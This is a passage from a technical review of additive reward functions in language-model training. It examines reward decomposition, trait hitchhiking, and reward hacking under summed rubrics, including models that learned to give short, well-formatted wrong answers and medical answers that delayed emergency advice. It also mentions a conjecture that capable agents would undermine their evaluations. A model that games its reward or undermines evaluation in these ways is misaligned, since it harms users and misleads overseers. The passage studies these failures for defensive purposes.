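| Go, with separately optimal values | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
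| Go, then pick the fast version | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go, then toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the separately optimal values gives 20 for "go", so an agent that relied on this sum would start the rewrite. It would then earn only 10 points, because no version gets 10 for each attribute, while staying would have earned 12. In the last two rows, the agent's later choice is fixed and the values add up correctly.

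The error is always an overestimate. The sum of the best results for each attribute is at least as large as the best total that one course of action can achieve, and the two are equal only if a single course of action is best for every attribute. Russell and Zimdars solve this by using a separate learner for each attribute but making each one predict the results of what the whole agent will do next.

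An analyst who decodes one value for speed and another for readability therefore has to know which policy each value is based on. The underlying reward may still be additive even if the two values don't add up to the total.

The same problem limits the log-odds test. In a predictable environment, training changes the log-odds of complete courses of action in proportion to their total rewards. The log-odds of a *first step* also depend on what could follow it. If an optimally trained policy can continue from that step in several ways $y$, each with total reward $r(y)$, the value of the step is

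$$V = \beta \ln \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 10$ and a reference model that picks each version of the rewrite half the time, the formula gives "go" a value of 10 for the whole reward, 6.2 for speed alone and 6.2 for readability alone. The separate values add up to 12.4, which again makes "go" look better than "stay". An additive reward therefore doesn't guarantee additive changes in the log-odds of single tokens or actions, so the test should use complete responses.

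### Is there one reward to decompose?

The main evidence for a stable reward is that choices are consistent within one kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and kind of outcome.

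The next experiment tested whether the models would write better to bring about outcomes they had ranked highly. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. A panel of language models compared the texts without seeing this promise. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, and the difference from 50% was within the margin of error. The models had room to improve, because urging them to do their best produced the better text 77% of the time.

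The fitted utilities may not motivate these models, or the models may write equally well whatever a sponsor promises. Either way, an analyst couldn't have used the utilities to predict the quality of the texts.

A utility fitted to a model's answers to one form of question may not fit its answers to another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for the most this person would pay, in dollars, for a flight, a flat or a hotel room. They also presented two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the offers equally good. If the person would pay at most 300 dollars for the first room and 250 for the second, and both cost 200, the price of the second should have to fall by 50 dollars.

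Ford and colleagues let every item have its own value and assumed only that a dollar of price lowers utility by a dollar. No set of values fitted any model's average answers. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and flats, and 19–45% for hotel rooms. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly implied opposite choices in 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model. These were again judgements on someone else's behalf, and people's stated values also change with the question. But the failure is more basic than a failure of additivity, because if no single utility fits the answers, no sum of attribute values can fit them either.

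Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) ran the most direct test across settings in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They fitted a weighted sum of money, inequality and environmental benefit to the choices of three open models, with a further parameter for how the weight on money was divided between the two players. The models answered 15 preference tests, ten established and five new. They also played three games with a partner, in which they contributed to a common fund, tried to prevent a shared loss or drew on a resource that could run out. The fit allowed for mistakes such as short-sighted planning and repeating the last move, to keep these from distorting the weights.

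In the preference tests, all three models put roughly as much weight on the partner's money as on their own. In the games, the weight on the partner's money was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was much lower than in the tests. Yet a utility fitted to one game still predicted choices in the others to some extent. This is the best evidence here that weights carry over to a new setting. That evidence would be stronger if the weights were less simple, since an agent that puts nearly all its weight on its own money is easy to describe in any game.

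Instructions could also set the weights. The fitted weights correlated at 0.83 to 0.92 with the priorities that Abels and colleagues had written into the prompts. A policy that follows stated priorities this closely may have few fixed priorities of its own. But when the prompt told a model to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the loss-prevention game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

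More capable models might be more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with scale. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers to a risk questionnaire were more strongly related to their judgements of written dilemmas when the models reasoned for longer. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, though, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the 8-billion-parameter Llama the least. A small model can look stable because it barely responds to the context.

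There is good evidence that capable policies make orderly trade-offs when the task, the role and the form of the question stay the same. In the hotel experiment, a weighted sum captured most of those trade-offs. But the evidence is against a policy applying the same weights everywhere. An analyst can let the weights vary with the context, as some reward models do. If the weights also have to vary with the form of the question, though, the analyst can't use them to predict the answer to a question in a new form.

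A more decisive experiment would start with a policy trained on a known additive reward. Researchers could estimate the attribute weights separately from the policy's log-odds, its choices and interventions on its activations, then check whether the estimates match each other and the weights in the training reward.

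## Predicting what training on a summed reward will produce

Even if a reward is a sum of known attribute values, those values aren't enough to predict what a policy will learn from it. Analysts estimate the values on ordinary responses, and training moves the policy away from such responses. How much each attribute changes also depends on how easily the policy can increase it.

### When a small coefficient dominates

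Suppose the reward is linear, $r = \sum_i w_i a_i$, and the attributes of the untrained model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Reweighting these answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the best policy under the usual penalty does, changes the average amount of attribute $i$ by

$$\Delta \bar a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, r)}{\beta}.$$

If the attributes are unrelated to each other, the change is $w_i s_i^2/\beta$, where $s_i$ is the attribute's standard deviation among the model's own answers. In this invented example, $\beta$ is 0.2:

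| | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 per step | 0.3 per hundred words |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 steps | 200 words |
| Change after training | +0.45 steps | +600 words |
| Reward gained | 0.45 | 1.8 |

One step of correctness adds as much reward as 333 extra words, yet length accounts for 80% of the reward gained. The penalty discourages improbable answers. Much longer answers were already fairly common and much more correct ones were rare, so increasing length incurred a smaller penalty.

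The reward gained from an attribute is $(w_i s_i)^2/\beta$, so an analyst can compare attributes by multiplying each one's coefficient $w_i$ by its standard deviation $s_i$. The standard deviation has to come from the policy's own answers to a single prompt. Answers pooled from many models usually vary more in correctness, which would make correctness look easier to improve than it is.

This gain can become a loss if the value of length to readers is nonlinear. Suppose the average answer grows from 800 to 1,400 words, but the annotators only saw answers of up to 1,000 words. If each hundred words beyond 1,000 reduces the value to readers by 0.3, the first 200 extra words add 0.6 and the next 400 subtract 1.2, for a net change of −0.6. The total value to readers then falls by 0.15 even though the reward rises by 2.25.

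Training can also change an attribute with a coefficient of zero, which could not be predicted from the list of attribute values alone. If a confident tone adds no reward but has a correlation of 0.5 with length, the formula predicts that it will rise by 1.5 standard deviations.

### Traits that rise without a reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call this *trait hitchhiking*. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure a trait of a response and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, and the average of $\omega$ is 1, so the trait changes by

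$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

In one experiment, a small language model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on giving the correct answer. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so following a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward on average than guessing. When suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine training runs produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, this effect stayed near zero.

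The equation accounted for the changes closely, with an average error below 0.016. But calculating $\omega$ requires the model produced by the training step, and Soubki and colleagues say the equation is meant to account for changes, not forecast them. Runs with the same reward and equally accurate suggestions also ended differently, so no summary of the reward could have predicted each outcome.

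In a second experiment, which is more useful for forecasting, the researchers selected internal features of another model by their correlation with reward before training. Positively correlated features generally rose during training, and negatively correlated ones generally fell. Most of this change occurred within the first three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy on the training problems continued to improve. The initial correlations therefore predicted the direction of early changes but not their eventual size.

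### Leaving out attributes that share a resource

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens in the long run if a reward leaves out some of what people care about. In their model, people's utility rises with each of $L$ attributes, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The optimiser maximises a proxy that rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the rest.

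Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

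| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first but eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. The utility is additive and the proxy has the right weights on the attributes it includes, so the loss isn't caused by an interaction between attributes or by a wrong weight.

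The loss here is small because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation makes utility arbitrarily low. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing attributes to extremes must eventually be impossible or undesirable. The latter condition holds, for example, when utility and resource costs are both additive and each attribute's benefit shrinks towards zero relative to its cost as the attribute grows.

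Whether the theorems apply to a language model depends on the attributes. In a short answer, adding caveats leaves less room for examples, but better reasoning can improve both correctness and clarity. The theorems also assume that optimisation continues to the limit, but a penalty or early stopping might end it near the middle row.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as its marginal utility divided by its marginal use of resources, which in this example is $1/(2s_i)$ for an attribute at level $s_i$. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two. At the midway point all four sensitivities are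 equal, so someone who kept measuring them would know to stop there. The guarantee for this second remedy requires an optimiser that doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time.

### Effort that follows the evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion with a model from the economics of employment contracts. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. People give quality $i$ the weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives it $r_i$ if it measures that quality. The agent behaves as if its weights were

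$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

for measured qualities and $(1-\lambda) w_i$ for unmeasured ones, where $\lambda$ is the evaluation's influence on its behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, unmeasured qualities never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and get less whenever every quality gets some.

They propose to predict distortions with the index $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, and state that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1. This isn't always true. Suppose three qualities matter equally, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so that effort is proportional to $\tilde w_i^2$:

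| | Evaluation weight | Index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.2 | 1.1 | 22% | 33% |
| Friendliness | 3 | 2 | 73% | 33% |
| Needed caveats | not measured | 0.5 | 5% | 33% |

Correctness has an index above 1 but gets too little effort, because friendliness attracts even more effort. The cut-off of 1 also depends on the reward's scale, which comparisons don't determine. The index is more useful as a ranking, but the ranking can also fail if some qualities take less effort to produce than others, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

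They expect worse distortions in agents with many tools, because pairs of tools can interact. With $T$ tools, they assume at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ qualities to evaluate, where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that interact. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, that gives 19 qualities for 10 tools and 1,090 for 100. A team that writes two checks per tool could cover all 19 but only 18% of the 1,090. These counts don't measure importance, though, and most of the unchecked interactions might hardly matter.

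The distortion a single overall score causes depends on which qualities it responds to, and a score equal to people's true utility would cause none. This counts against Wang and Huang's further argument that a single score covers only one quality because it is one number. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to undermine the evaluation itself.

### A rising sum and falling accuracy

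Training can also make a model worse on an attribute that the reward includes. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The reward was the unweighted sum of three scores, each from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3.

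According to the researchers, training led to mostly short, wrong answers because a sum gives the same reward to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right one. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so they improve first. Once nearly all answers are short and wrong, the model rarely produces a correct one that training could reinforce.

Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. Each of the $K$ scores gets the weight

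$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j},$$

where $S_i$ is large if the score lags behind the others, $V_i$ if it is unstable, and $P_i$ if it has stopped improving. For example, if accuracy averages 0.3 and the other two 0.9, the lag term alone gives accuracy a weight of 2.3 and the others 0.34 each. A short wrong answer then earns 0.68 instead of 2.

The table shows averages over three sets of test problems. DRBO-delta is an existing method that gives more weight to scores that are improving.

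| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

DRBO-delta beat fixed equal weights on all three scores, so training on the fixed sum produced a policy that scored lower on that same sum than DRBO-delta's policy did. This supports the explanation that training got stuck. AMRP gained accuracy, but its equally weighted average is lower than the fixed sum's, so it is an improvement only for someone who gives accuracy more than equal weight.

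Such a person could also use a fixed sum with a higher weight on accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which raised accuracy to 45.9. But with those weights, a wrong answer that satisfies both easy criteria still earns as much as a correct one that satisfies neither. They didn't report a fixed weight on accuracy high enough to make the correct answer earn more.

The damage also depended on the optimiser and the task. The experiments above used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. With the same equal weights, two other training algorithms reached accuracies of 52.5 and 54.3. A fixed sum is also less risky when its attributes don't compete. When the scores were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together, AMRP was barely better than the fixed sum (79.5 against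 78.9).

### One missed emergency and many small gains

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to wait until morning. A reward gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 1 point for each useful extra, such as explaining a blood test. An answer with the emergency advice and four extras gets 9 points, which is less than the 12 points for an answer with twelve extras and no emergency advice.

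Raising the weight on the emergency advice above 8 would reverse this choice. But if the policy can add extras without limit, no fixed weight is high enough.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in real training. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. The reward was a weighted sum of the criteria. They measured *coverage*, the score on rubrics like those in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria that training didn't use. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters.

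The incentive was already visible in edits to the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point, so the 0.9-point drop was indistinguishable from noise.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
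|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure conditions) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights made little difference, but changing how the judge combined the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria caused some of the loss. It can't explain all of the loss, because every trained model in the table remained far below the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. An AI judge gave the appropriateness scores, but two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the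 untrained model to the one trained on the sum.

The sum didn't fail everywhere. In writing, training on it raised a comparable measure of appropriateness by 16 points.

### Groups, vetoes and prerequisites

An all-or-nothing group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, a group with weight $W$ has the expected reward $W\prod_i p_i$. A small improvement in criterion $i$ then pays at the rate

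$$W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j.$$

Suppose a policy meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and the group is rewarded only when all three are met. Improving the hard criterion raises the expected reward by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the group's weight per unit of probability, and improving an easy one raises it by 0.18. In a sum with equal weights, improving any of the three would raise it by a third. Strict grouping may not be necessary, however, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well, with an appropriateness of 36.3.

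A veto applies the same idea to the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by a yes-or-no score for each hard constraint:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_k s_k.$$

In the chest pain example, answer A keeps its 9 points and answer B gets 0, no matter how many extras B adds. The formula works only if $r$ can't be negative, since otherwise breaking a rule would raise a bad answer's reward to zero. Vetoes also magnify judging errors. With ten constraints and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a flawless answer keeps its reward only about 60% of the time.

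Another problem is that a policy learns nothing in GRPO from a set of answers that all get the same reward. When ProRubric merged all criteria into one group, this happened with about two thirds of the sets.

*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on AI agent safety, limits the veto to one dimension of the rubric. Breaking a non-negotiable rule gives that dimension a penalty score, and the reward is a weighted average over dimensions. If the penalty is −1 and two other equally weighted dimensions each score +1, the reward is 0.33, so high scores on the other dimensions can offset the violation.

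Labeling a criterion as essential doesn't give it a veto. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) include an "Essential" category in which an omission "invalidates the response", but if the reward is a weighted sum, the omission only lowers the score.

Other designs make criteria depend on one another. For example, an explanation of how to take a drug should get no credit if the drug is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of such dependencies to adjust the scores before adding them up. The simplest such adjustment is an interaction term, $w\,s_1 s_2$, which gives credit for the second criterion only if the answer also meets the first. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality. Their model accounts for how difficult each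 criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. This suits criteria that all reflect the same quality, but safety and style may not.

### Curves and limits

A sum can discourage very low scores without any interaction. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transform a reward before adding it to others. In the version they chose, a harmlessness reward $h$ becomes

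$$f(h) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+h) & \text{if } h > 0, \\ 2h & \text{if } h \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The transformation gives less and less credit for improving an already harmless answer, and it counts harm double. Suppose one answer scores −3 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness, and another scores 1 and 0.5. The plain sum is higher for the first answer (2 versus 1.5), but the transformed sum is higher for the second (1.2 versus −1).

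The new reward is no longer linear in harmlessness and helpfulness, but it is still additive, so enough helpfulness can still outweigh harm. If the first answer scored 8 on helpfulness, it would again get the higher reward, 2 against 1.2. The threshold also depends on where the reward's zero lies, which comparisons don't determine.

An AI judge compared two versions of a two-billion-parameter model, one trained with the transformation and one trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, it found the first more harmless in 75% of comparisons. More than half of the comparisons were ties, and counting each as half a win lowers the figure to 61%. By the same measure, helpfulness was about equal, at 52%. A simpler version that doubled the penalty for harm but left positive scores unchanged reached 57% on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness, so the heavier penalty may matter more than the logarithm.

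Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, limit how much any one criterion can contribute. They observe that criteria with equal weights don't have equal influence. If a judge's score rises by an average gain of $\Delta_k$ when an answer meets criterion $k$, the criterion's effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$, so criteria with larger gains count for more. But equalising the gains made the rankings worse, partly because rescaling a weak signal also magnifies its noise. In one test, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Clipping extreme scores gave the best rankings of the methods they compared.

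A constraint sets a minimum instead of a price. For example, a developer could maximise helpfulness on condition that average safety is at least $\tau$. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite earlier work that set such thresholds for individual rewards. A standard way to enforce one is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{helpfulness}] + \mu\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{safety}] - \tau\big)$$

and raise $\mu$ for as long as safety falls short. This is a weighted sum whose weight adjusts to the policy's behaviour, so extra helpfulness can't buy a permanently lower average. But a condition on the average still permits individual violations. A requirement that 99% of emergency answers recommend an ambulance allows one in a hundred to omit it.

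### The case for keeping the sum

Linear rewards have practical advantages. Shi and Knox defend them as easy to interpret and note that their method of fitting weights only makes sense for linear rewards. They also cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument that the attributes themselves can capture nonlinear effects. For example, an all-or-nothing group of criteria can enter the sum as one yes-or-no attribute. The sum stays easy to read as long as there are only a few such attributes.

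Sums of named scores may also be harder to exploit than a single learned score. Go and colleagues reported that their compositional preference models were more robust to over-optimisation than ordinary preference models, and Fan and colleagues describe rubric rewards similarly. The medical results show that this robustness has limits, but named criteria make a failure easier to diagnose because a developer can see which criteria the policy is earning its reward from.

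### What an audit can conclude

An additive summary can help show that a reward contains a bad incentive. If rewriting answers to add jargon raises their scores while their correctness stays the same, the developer has a flaw in the reward to fix, regardless of how it would have affected the policy in training. Combined with how much each attribute varies among the policy's own answers, the summary also gives a reasonable first guess at which attributes will change most early in training.

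A policy may be unsafe even if safety has the largest coefficient, depending on how many other points it can collect and how easily. An attribute with a coefficient near zero can still change during training, as happened in the models that learned to follow wrong suggestions. The summary gives no information about attributes it leaves out, and even if it fits well on average, it can have large errors on the unusual combinations that training may find.

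An auditor can test some of these risks before training by editing answers in the ways a policy might exploit, such as adding ten trivial points while deleting the crucial one. During training, the auditor can refit the attribute values on the policy's latest answers and track qualities that the reward leaves out. These checks need to start early because, in a repeat of the medical training with the summed reward, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.
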